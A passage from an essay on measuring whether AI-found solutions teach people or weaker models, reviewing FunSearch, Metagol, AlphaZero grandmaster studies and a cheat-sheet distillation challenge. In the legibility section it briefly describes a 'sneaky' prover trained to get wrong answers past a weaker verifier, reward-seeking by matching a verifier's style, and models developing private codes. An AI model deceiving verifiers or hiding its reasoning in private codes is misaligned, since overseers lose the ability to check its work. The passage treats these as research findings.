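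From this analysis they made a rule with two adjustable thresholds. It puts an item in a bin where it fits tightly enough. If there is none, it uses a bin that would have plenty of room left over, and failing that, a new bin. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, the rule beat all the evolved rules they tested, including on the distributions those rules had evolved for, though there the margins were under 1 per cent. The comparison on other distributions favours the new rule, because the evolved rules kept their original numbers. Sim and colleagues retuned some evolved rules, with little effect, but only on the original kinds of items. A fair test would retune both the new rule and the evolved rules on every distribution.

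The analysis still gives a reader a reason to expect failure in some cases, which the code doesn't. The rule gives up space now for the chance of better matches later, so it needs many items still to come and few small enough to fill the gaps. With fewer than 90 items, FS1 does worse than Best Fit. The extension here relied on human analysis, and Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them, much as the hint helped AlphaEvolve.

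### What re-derivation misses

FSW is short enough that a reader could memorise it, write it out a week later and get a high detail score for re-derivation, but still might not know what to do with items of other sizes. Another reader who remembered only the reason for the two thresholds couldn't reproduce FSW's formula, but could design a rule for new items and say when not to use it. The second reader, who has the strategy, would do better on a transfer task.

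A transfer test also distinguishes a plan that works on one problem from one that works on related problems. "Try every placement" earns full marks as a plan for the case tree but leaves a reader no better prepared for the next board. But a failure to transfer is harder to interpret than a failure to re-derive. The text may have conveyed no strategy, or the reader may have learned one that doesn't apply to the chosen problems, as when someone learns the rule for odd m from *Claude's Cycles* and is tested on even m.

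### How the choice of variants decides the result

An evaluator can make the case tree and the colouring argument look equal by testing only the two pairs of opposite corners, where both succeed, or only the 1,024 opposite-colour pairs, where neither does. On the same-colour pairs, the colouring argument does better in almost every case. All three sets consist of near variants on the same board, so grading problems by their distance from the original doesn't stop the choice of test set from determining the result.

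Sim and colleagues' data contain a real reversal. They made a second test set by evolving instances on which one rule beats all the others. Item sizes ran from 20 to 100, the range for which FS1 and another FunSearch rule, FS2, were evolved. For each rule, the table gives the share of the instances it did not win on which it came within 1 per cent of the winner.

| Test set | Best Fit | FS1 | FS2 |
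|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved instances, sizes 20 to 100 | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Independent benchmark | 40% | 30% | 27% |

FS2 leads on one set and Best Fit on the other. FS2's figure hardly changes, so most of the reversal comes from the change in Best Fit's figure. Both sets contain new instances, and either could have appeared alone in a paper as a test of generalisation. An evaluator who had fixed the evolved set in advance would have followed the protocol and still favoured FS2, because that set's items came from the same range as FS2's training data. The choice of test family therefore needs its own justification, preferably from people who know which variants matter in the field and haven't seen the solution.

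## Teaching experiments with people

A transfer test shows how well readers solve related problems after studying a solution. A teaching experiment also tests them beforehand, so it shows how much they improved. The teaching gain is the improvement of learners who studied the solution minus the improvement of comparable learners who did not. If B and A are a group's average scores before and after, then

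G = (A − B, with the solution) − (A − B, without it).

Suppose one group's scores rise from 30 to 60 per cent after an hour with a cleaned-up solution, and another's rise from 30 to 45 per cent after an hour with only the theorem statement and some solved cases. The gain from the solution is 15 percentage points, because its readers would have made half of their 30-point improvement by thinking about the problem without it. To measure the effect of the cleanup, the evaluator adds a group that studies the raw version and subtracts its gain from the gain for the cleaned-up version.

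### Michie's criteria for machine learning

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie made a requirement of this kind part of his account of machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his three criteria:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it sees more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a set of rules.
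- An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who have studied only the training data.

Michie was writing about hypotheses that a program learns from data, but the distinction also applies to proofs. A Lean proof is symbolic whatever its length, so even one with 13 million lines meets something like the strong criterion. Only the ultra-strong criterion involves a reader. It compares people who are taught the hypothesis with people who study the data alone, and the second group corresponds to the group that sees only the theorem statement.

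*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do science, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations. A teaching gain therefore depends on both the solution and the kind of learner, so an evaluator should report who the learners were.

### The endgame that an expert studied

In the 1980s, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed a complete database of the chess ending with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. It gives the result and the best moves for every position. Chess authorities had long believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. The database showed that the bishops generally win, though this can take as many as 66 moves.

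John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, then studied the database at length to see whether an expert could extract a strategy from it. Michie and his colleague Ivan Bratko wrote about the attempt. By the usual account, Roycroft could describe the broad course of the win but never learned to play all of it reliably.

A trial with one expert and no comparison group can't measure a teaching gain. Still, Roycroft's difficulty is more informative than a success would have been, because a success might have come from his own skill at analysis. He had difficulty despite that skill, plenty of time and perfect information. He could also use the database to find out at once what would happen if a piece stood on a different square. Asking readers to answer such questions themselves is a good test of their understanding, but giving them unlimited answers doesn't produce that understanding.

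Programs can compress such data into rules, but the rules may also be hard to read. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that early programs learned decision trees for chess endings that were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. One later system limited each definition to about seven clauses, following a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

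### Teaching people a learned rule

Muggleton and colleagues describe their experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The participants were 43 undergraduates who knew Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The task came from an invented chemistry, in which two items were related if a chain of two links led from one to the other. This rule was the grandparent relation in disguise, with invented items in place of people and two kinds of link in place of "mother" and "father".

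Muggleton and colleagues randomly assigned the students to two groups. One group of 22 studied examples, tried to state the rule, and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, saw Metagol's rules, and took only the later test. Only one student worked out the correct rule from the examples, and the table excludes that student, as the published analysis does.

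| Group | Score with examples only (out of 7) | Score with Metagol's rules (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first, 21 students | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Rules at once, 21 students | not tested | 4.33 |

Scores in the top row rise by 3.48 points, but those students had already worked on the problem and taken a similar test. Comparing each group's first test is fairer and gives 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points. This still overstates how useful the rules were, because it leaves out the student who needed no help. Including that student, who had full marks, raises the examples-only average to 2.00 and lowers the estimate to 2.33 points. That is still about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few lines of text.

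Students had to apply the rule to new cases, so a student who followed it mechanically could get full marks without noticing that it defined the grandparent relation. The experiment shows that people can use a rule they couldn't have found, but not that they learned how to look for such rules.

### Shorter rules and better names

Another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues tested something close to lemma extraction. They gave 78 students Prolog programs for four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program had the uninformative name p, and students answered seven questions about it. Half of the programs each student saw included an extra definition, p1, which meant "parent". Using p1 shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three.

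The extra definition did not help in general. The only sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program, among students who saw meaningless labels instead of "father" and "mother" and were asked to name the relation only after the questions. They scored about 1.6 points higher with p1, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Length was a poor guide to difficulty here too. The ancestor program has only four rules, with or without p1, but it is recursive, which means it defines "ancestor" partly in terms of "ancestor". The 78 students averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on ancestor and 6.2 on great-grandparent. Everyone saw ancestor last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference.

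Students who recognised what a program meant did much better. On the ancestor program, the 32 who gave it a correct name scored 5.75 on average, and the 39 who gave it a wrong one scored 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a familiar idea may make the questions easier, or that working through the questions may reveal the idea. Telling students to think of a name before answering didn't help. If recognition helps, a cleanup that introduces a lemma may need to connect that lemma with something the reader already knows.

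### Explanations that make people worse

Ai and colleagues define the explanatory effect of a learned rule as the accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the rule minus the accuracy of people who learned from the examples on their own. This is a teaching gain measured without testing people beforehand, and it can be negative.

The experiments used simple two-player games. One was the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in a different layout. A player wins by controlling three cells on one island or three cells with the same resource. Because the layout hides the resemblance, players can't rely on what they already know about noughts and crosses. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. Some learned with text and pictures based on rules from a program called MIPlain, while others learned unaided.

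MIPlain's rules use pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, X should make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none. Suppose X holds the top left and bottom right corners of an ordinary board, and O holds the centre and the bottom left corner. If X takes the top right corner, X has one pair along the top row and another down the right column. The move also blocks O's only pair. O can block only one of X's pairs, so X wins.

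A player could reach the same conclusion without counting pairs by using the rule that a good move leaves O with no reply that prevents an immediate win. An earlier program, MIGO, learned the rule in this form. In the example, four squares are empty after X's move, so the player would have to imagine four replies and look for a winning answer to each, whereas counting pairs takes a single look at the board. But even with pairs, MIPlain's rule for winning in three moves is a chain of five definitions that also uses the rule for winning in two.

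Ai and colleagues propose that a rule can teach people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both the complexity of the rule's description and how much a person has to keep track of while applying it. The second quantity resembles the working-memory load that Lindsay and colleagues calculate for reading a proof. In Ai and colleagues' trials, people did significantly better than unaided learners when they received explanations within the window, and significantly worse when the explanations fell outside it.

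Ai and colleagues conclude that only short rules that are simple to apply can help. That is a strong claim to base on two small games, and the exact limits surely vary with the reader. Their finding that an explanation could leave people worse off than no explanation is more important for judging cleanup. This happened even though MIPlain's rules were explicit and the data contained no errors. A plausible reason is that people gave up a rough method of their own for a procedure they couldn't carry out. An evaluator who compared only the cleaned-up and raw versions would miss this harm, because both might be worse than giving readers only the theorem.

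A later trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), tested whether written explanations could teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about next. It also tested whether the strategy carried over across three related domains. Concise explanations written by experts helped people who had started with higher scores. Explanations from a pipeline that used language models gave no advantage over learning alone, although a language model judge had rated them above the experts' explanations.

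The results are exploratory, and a benefit that appears only among stronger learners could be due to chance. But if it is real, averaging over all learners could hide it. The trial also suggests that cleaning up a solution so that a model rates it highly may not help people learn more from it.

### How Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero

The rules in these experiments were simple enough for novices. By contrast, the most ambitious attempt to teach people something a machine found involved four of the world's strongest chess players. The machine was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for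 ideas that human players lack. They later published a revised account in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. The difference probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rated as inferior.

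They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal activations. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The aim is to make the sum of the absolute values of the weights as small as possible, subject to

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

A list of zeros would also satisfy this, so the calculation needs an extra condition to exclude it. If the activations were just two numbers, (5, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the inferior one, v could put all its weight on the first number and ignore the second. Keeping the weights small removes any that aren't needed to separate the lines. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

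This produces many candidate vectors, including familiar ideas and accidents of a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separates the good line from the bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version on less than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the full version on some prototypes and tested it on others. They also trained a copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from general improvement in play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

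The other stage tested novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability stage, and the novelty stage removed 27.1 per cent of those, leaving about 17.

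The novelty score depends on how AlphaZero represents positions. A concept that human players know well can still pass if the network encodes it in a way that the sampled human games don't reproduce. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, so it may have learned easily from examples that would mean little to a person.

### What the grandmasters learned

The preprint thanks the participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results don't identify which scores belong to whom. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players, in three phases:

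1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations.
3. The player tried four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. They did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together or describe the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

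| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move in front of the opposing king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the king's position just enough that White can give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same line would lose for White. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

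All four players improved, and the improvement may be real, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. Each concept's change is a whole number, the changes add up to 11, and eight are positive and two negative, so the standard error across concepts is at least 0.32.

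The study also had no control group of players, so the 22-point rise is only the first bracket in the formula for teaching gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase may have led the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue, reasonably, that players at this level look for such moves anyway, but even a grandmaster might search differently after seeing a dozen puzzles whose answers all go against ordinary principles. If practice and this change in searching accounted for 10 of the 22 points, for example, the teaching gain would be 12.

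The right comparison would have been other grandmasters who studied strong but unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues used this control for the student network but not for the human players.

The results may also understate the effect of the teaching. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles but chose a different one, which counted as a failure. They also had limited time to study. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed it afterwards in a new puzzle for the same concept, which involves accepting a loss of material in return for space. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player had not learned the concept.

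The players in this study received no text that stated a strategy, so even a proper gain would have been unusual. Schut and colleagues described the concepts only in their papers, and they warn that these descriptions may not capture everything. If the players learned something, they worked out the pattern from examples, as Roycroft tried to do. But in their case a program had already selected examples that shared an idea, which is a form of cleanup.

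### How many learners a test needs

The rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group, where d is the difference between the groups' true averages in standard deviations, comes from a standard calculation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. A medium effect of d = 0.5 takes 64 people per group, and a large one of d = 0.8 takes 25.

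With the four grandmasters split into two pairs, an effect would have to be at least 2.8 standard deviations to be detected reliably, and even that figure is too low because the formula is too optimistic for such small groups. Twelve experts in two groups of six could reliably detect only effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. With so few readers, a simple comparison between groups would usually find no effect even if the cleanup were very good.

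Testing each person more than once reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences in skill. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same person. If the evaluator uses a test beforehand to adjust the later scores, each group needs only (1 − ρ²) times as many people. If each person instead works under both conditions, the experiment needs about 16(1 − ρ)/d² people in total. The table gives the total number of people for ρ = 0.7, an illustrative value.

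| Design | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, tested once | 128 | 50 |
| Two groups, adjusted for an earlier test | 66 | 26 |
| The same people under both conditions | 20 | 8 |

Nobody can study the cleaned-up version of a proof and then read the raw version as if for the first time. The bottom row therefore requires several solutions of similar difficulty, though it looks very attractive. One expert reads solution P cleaned up and solution Q raw, another reads P raw and Q cleaned up, and so on through the group. This balances out differences between the solutions, but it can't remove carry-over, as when a reader learns from a well-organised proof how to approach the raw one that follows.

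A similar design would have worked with the grandmasters. Each player could have taken the first test on eight concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers for four of them chosen at random, and then tried new puzzles on all eight. Practice and a general willingness to play strange moves would raise scores on every concept, so any extra improvement on the four they studied would be evidence that the player had learned those concepts.

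This design can produce evidence from a single expert. There are 70 ways to choose four concepts from eight, so if teaching had no effect, the chance that the four taught concepts would show the four largest improvements is 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent. Such a result would support a conclusion about that expert only. But in a field with four experts, the question that matters may be whether those four can learn from a solution.

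Giving each person more puzzles would make each score more precise, but would not show how other people would do. The design also doesn't work for an isolated theorem whose proof contains one idea, because one idea can't be divided into taught and untaught parts.

### Practice, teachers and examples

People can learn from taking the earlier test. Learners who have just failed to prove a theorem know which part is hard, and may get more out of a solution than learners who haven't tried. In the chemistry experiment, students who had first struggled with the examples scored 0.91 points higher with Metagol's rules than students who saw the rules at once. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction. A control group that takes the same tests accounts for ordinary practice, but not for the possibility that the solution helps only people who have tried the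 problem first. To check for this, the evaluator could skip the earlier test for half of each group.

A teacher, like a strong reader, adds ideas that are not in the text. If a mathematician gives a lecture based on the case tree for the chessboard, she may well say "colour the squares", and her students will then do very well on the next board because of an idea that did not come from the case tree. One remedy is to give learners only the text. Another is to assign several teachers at random to the cleaned-up and raw versions, record the lessons, and check whether each idea in a lesson appears in the text the teacher received. The teachers should not have seen the other version or known the theorem's usual proof.

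This is harder when an AI model teaches through conversation, because each learner gets a different lesson. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that such conversations could help people learn things that AI models have learned and people haven't. They accept that the learner's replies become part of the method, so results are hard to reproduce and their causes hard to isolate. They suggest asking the model for a summary at the end of each conversation. An evaluator could then give the summary to new learners to find out how much can be learned from a fixed text and how much requires a conversation.

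The choice of examples can matter as much as the explanation. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one neural network to teach another by choosing examples. In one task, the student had to work out the boundaries of a hidden rectangle from two points inside it. When both networks trained together, they developed a private code that let the student find the rectangle, but a person could see no connection between the points and the rectangle's boundaries. Milli and colleagues next trained the student on random points, then kept it fixed while the teacher learned. This time the teacher chose points near opposite corners, as people do when they teach this task.

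Someone trying to infer a rectangle from example points learns much more from two points near opposite corners than from two random points inside it. If the cleaned-up version of a solution comes with well-chosen examples and the raw version comes with none, a teaching experiment measures the combined effect of the examples and the reorganised proof. That is acceptable for testing whether the whole package teaches. To test whether the proof itself became clearer, the evaluator has to give every group the same examples, including the group that sees only the theorem.

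## AI models as stand-in readers

A stand-in reader is an AI model that takes the place of a human learner in a test of whether a text conveys a method. Unlike a person, it can read two versions of the same proof without the first affecting how it reads the second, because the experimenter can clear its context between trials. The experimenter can also repeat the test thousands of times, often for about a cent per trial, and can choose a model too weak to solve the problems unaided, which leaves room for the text to help.

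A thousand trials with one model give a precise estimate of how that model does, but they still test only one reader, so they don't show how another model or a person would do.

### The distillation challenge

In March 2026, Terence Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a public experiment of this kind with the SAIR Foundation, where Tao is on the board. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), the announcement on Tao's blog What's new, compares the task to condensing a course into the one sheet of paper a student may take into an exam. The material to condense is the Equational Theories Project's findings on which algebraic laws imply which others, reported in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), by Bolan, Breitner and colleagues. The idea came partly from *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), by Honda, Murakami and Zhang, in which a model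 writes the sheet, whereas anyone could write one for the challenge.

In the first stage, each entrant submitted a text file of at most 10 kilobytes. The organisers' software inserted two laws into the text and sent it to three fixed models: GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. The models had no tools or extra training, and had to determine whether the first law implies the second. According to the announcement, cheap models are right about 50 per cent of the time unaided, no better than chance, and 55 to 60 per cent of the time with a suitable text.

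The 10-kilobyte limit penalises long texts, as a measure of description length does, but here a reader determines what the text is worth. The limit also forces a sheet to be general, because the project's 22 million answers would take about 2.75 megabytes at one bit each, some 270 times the limit. But it allows 50 bytes for each of the 200 public practice problems, which could be enough to list their answers, so the organisers scored the entries on private problems.

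*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, a blog post by the entrant Debtirtha Saha, explains how one sheet works. The sheet lists nine operations, each with a quick test for whether a law holds. For the operation a ◇ b = a, a law holds exactly when both sides begin with the same variable. The law x ◇ x = x passes this test and x ◇ y = y ◇ x fails it, so the first doesn't imply the second. If none of the nine operations separates the two laws, the model has to answer "true". That answer can be wrong, since some other operation might separate them.

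Saha's sheet came 85th among 1,061 participants, with an average accuracy of 57.7 per cent.

| Model | Normal problems | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 51.0% | 65.8% |

Saha suggests that Gemma did best on the extra-hard problems because smaller models follow a procedure literally, while larger ones depart from it. Each entry also received an F1 score for one of the two possible answers, which combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases where that answer is correct it finds. On the extra-hard problems, GPT-OSS had an F1 score of 66.4 per cent and an accuracy of 49.7 per cent, which implies that practically all its correct answers were that answer. Gemma's scores imply that about three quarters of its correct answers were the other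 one. The models may therefore have differed more in which answer they tended to give than in how well they followed the sheet.

Saha reports no scores without the sheet. Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, reports that GPT-OSS gets about 92 per cent of normal problems right without one. That figure comes from other problems and settings, but it raises the possibility that Saha's sheet made GPT-OSS perform worse, as MIPlain's more complex rules did for human players.

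### The reported ceiling

Cázares also entered the challenge and tested more than 40 sheets over five weeks. The main test set, hard3, has 400 problems with nearly equal numbers of true and false implications. Without a sheet, GPT-OSS scored 59.75 per cent. It recognised 82.6 per cent of the true implications but only 38.0 per cent of the false ones. The best sheet, at 2,252 bytes, raised the score to 79.25 per cent. The longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54 per cent on a sample of 50 problems.

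Cázares calls the plateau between roughly 60 and 79 per cent a "single-prompt ceiling" and argues that a prompt can help a model apply the mathematics it knows more reliably but can't teach it new mathematics. The evidence for a ceiling is thin, since it comes mostly from one person's attempts, and another entrant's sheet reached 81.3 per cent on hard3. There is much better evidence that high scores are fragile. Cázares's best sheet scored only 55.5 per cent on the organisers' benchmark, no better than GPT-OSS scores without a sheet. Other entrants' sheets scored very differently on hard3 than on hard2, a public set of 200 problems.

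| Sheet, read by GPT-OSS | hard2 | hard3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on hard2 | 99.0% | 56.3% |
| Best on hard3, which its entrant labelled "overfitted" | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| Decision tree based on five features of the first law | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Only sheet above 65% on both | 83.0% | 70.8% |

The decision tree uses features such as nesting depth and the number of variables. It contains no algebra, so it gives a reader no reason why any law implies another. Yet judged only by its score on hard2, it would rank above most sheets that do contain algebra.

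The sheets that came closest to stating a strategy were four by Cázares that introduced a mathematical framework, such as looking for invariants. Three of them scored 58 to 62 per cent on a sample of 50 problems where the baseline was 68, though differences of this size could easily be chance. If they are real, models and people may differ in which texts help them most, because a student would probably learn more from an explained invariant than from a table of operations. However, Cázares mentions an unpublished sheet, grounded in theory, whose writer reported about 70 per cent on all three models.

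True-or-false questions also can't show whether a model knows why a rule holds or only knows the rule. As with the 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard, a model could answer every case correctly by applying a one-sentence rule without being able to prove it.

### Solvers with Lean certificates

The second stage required proofs. Under the rules in SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, entrants submit a program of up to 500 kilobytes, and every answer needs a certificate that Lean accepts. The certificate is a proof if the implication is true, or an operation that satisfies the first law but not the second if it is false. There is no partial credit, so guessing earns nothing. The program may consult a language model but doesn't have to.

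*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a solver that got 199 of 200 problems right in the official evaluation and tied for sixth place. It alternates between searching for counterexamples and searching for proofs, starting with the methods that need the least computation. It tries small operation tables, applies the first law directly, and then derives new equations to use as further rules. When Kissas reran it with the language model switched off, it solved the same 199 problems, though it is unknown whether the official run used the model. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) reports that its solver produced accepted certificates for all 1,889 public problems in local runs, without calling a language model.

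These are strong results for automated proof, but they no longer test what a text conveys, because a computer runs the file and nobody has to read it. The file would run equally well with every comment deleted and every name replaced by a random string. Tao had hoped that the winning sheets would capture productive techniques that might also apply elsewhere, and the solvers may well contain some. Rózsa, for example, checks whether the first law forces a ◇ b = a, as Kinyon showed for law 650. But its score doesn't show whether someone reading its 175 kilobytes of code would notice this technique or be able to use it.

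Kissas also tried the solver on 821 false implications, nearly all of which have only infinite counterexamples. It solved 147, always with the same infinite construction or its mirror image. The program can only repeat this construction, but a reader who understood why it works might be able to vary it for the cases where the program failed.

A better test would combine the two stages by having a weak model read a short text and then produce certificates for new problems without running the solver. The second stage let entrants use a language model in roughly this way, but they had no reason to if ordinary search was enough.

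### Scoring an explanation by a student's gain

The challenge is a special case of a more general method. In "Evaluating Explanations", Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) measured the value of an explanation by how much it helps a student model learn to predict the answers of a teacher model. One student trains on the teacher's answers alone, and another trains on the same answers with explanations. The score is

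accuracy of the student trained with explanations − accuracy of the student trained without them.

The explanations in that study indicated which parts of an input had influenced the teacher. The student had them only during training, so an explanation that merely gave away an answer would help little on a new question. The test was closed-book, like re-derivation, whereas the cheat sheets are available during the test.

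Gu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they trained one copy of a model on raw proofs and another on shortened ones. The teachability filter in the AlphaZero study also has this form. All of these methods need many training examples. A single machine proof is too little to train on, so an evaluator judging one cleaned-up solution has to put it in the model's context, as in the challenge. The evaluator can then give the same model the raw version in some trials and the cleaned-up version in others.

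### Legibility to weaker models

A student's gain can also serve as a training target. In "Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs" (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful one could earn reward by learning whatever style the verifier accepts.

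Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to check. Training with the game made the helpful prover more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. Checkability is legibility in a narrow sense, since a reader can check a solution, such as the case tree for the chessboard, without learning a strategy from it.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a text helps its reader. It examines reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. The experimenters cut each trace at several points, gave the increasingly long openings to weaker models, and recorded how their accuracy changed with length. They used 84,396 traces from 12 models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. Traces from state-of-the-art open models were relatively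 inefficient and helped weaker models relatively little.

When a weak model's accuracy is plotted against how much of a trace it has read, the shape of the curve is more useful than its endpoint. Suppose the model solves 30 per cent of problems alone and 90 per cent after reading the full trace. If it reaches 80 per cent after the first quarter, the opening probably contains a plan that the model can carry out. If it stays near 30 per cent until the last few lines, the model may be copying the result. But an early rise isn't conclusive, because some traces include a guess at the answer near the start.

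*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies models during training that rewards them for answers a program can verify. In its legibility test, a reader model sees an unfinished trace without the problem and has to predict the final answer. In one example from the instructions, the trace shows that some tickets cost 36 dollars and breaks off at "Sam's change is 50 −", so the answer is 14. Hiding the problem prevents the reader from ignoring the trace and solving it independently, which removes much of the reader's contribution. But the reader can complete a subtraction without knowing why the writer chose it. In another version of the test, each model reads its own traces. A model that can continue its own traces when other models can't may be using something like a private code.

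### Leaked answers and earlier exposure

A text can raise a student's score by containing the answer. In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction for explanations of a model's outputs, called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They first check whether a student can predict the output from the explanation without seeing the question. If it can, the explanation leaks the output. They then measure the benefit of explanations separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and average the two results equally. Suppose nine in ten cases leak, and explanations improve accuracy by 40 points in those cases and 2 points in the others. The adjusted benefit is 21 points, while the average over all cases is 36.2.

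The main protection against a cleaned-up proof leaking answers to the student model is to test the model on problems that the text doesn't mention. Answers can still leak in a few ways. For example, if the answer to every test problem is "impossible", a text about one impossible board will help a model that has learned only to repeat that word.

Earlier exposure is harder to control. Clearing a model's context removes the previous trial but not what the model learned in training, and the colouring argument for the chessboard appears in many books and web pages. An evaluator can exclude people who already know the argument. With a model, a comparison group that sees only the statement corrects for knowledge the model uses unprompted, but not for knowledge that a text might trigger. For example, a cleaned-up proof containing the word "parity" might prompt a model to recall an argument that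 the proof doesn't contain.

One control is to give the model only a cue, such as the name of the method or a single keyword. If the cue raises the score as much as the whole proof does, the proof has mostly served as a reminder. Another control is to disguise the problem, as Muggleton and colleagues did when they turned the grandparent relation into invented chemistry. Using a model whose training ended before the solution appeared prevents it from recalling that solution, but not older work that uses the same idea.

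### Texts fitted to one model

Anyone who revises a text until a model's score rises may be adapting it to that model's habits. Cázares's two best-known sheets contain much the same material in a different order. GPT-OSS's score rose from 71.8 to 79.25 per cent when one check was moved ahead of the table of operations, though Cázares notes that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Few people would react this way to a reordered page. A 4,306-byte sheet that got 78.3 per cent on one small set with GPT-OSS made Llama answer "false" to every problem.

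The model's settings also affect its score. With a limit of 2,048 output tokens, Gemma scored 50 per cent using Cázares's best sheet, because it ran out of space before it finished checking for counterexamples. With 8,192 tokens, it scored 85 per cent on 20 problems. An evaluator who used the smaller limit would have blamed the sheet for a low score caused by the limit.

Testing the final text on models that nobody used while writing it gives some protection, as does having another writer paraphrase the cleaned-up proof. If the benefit disappears after paraphrasing, it depended on the wording. When Milli and colleagues trained networks together, the networks developed a private code for rectangles, which would fail both checks. Agreement among models is still weaker evidence than it seems, because many models learn from similar text and may share the same habits.

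### Whether models predict people

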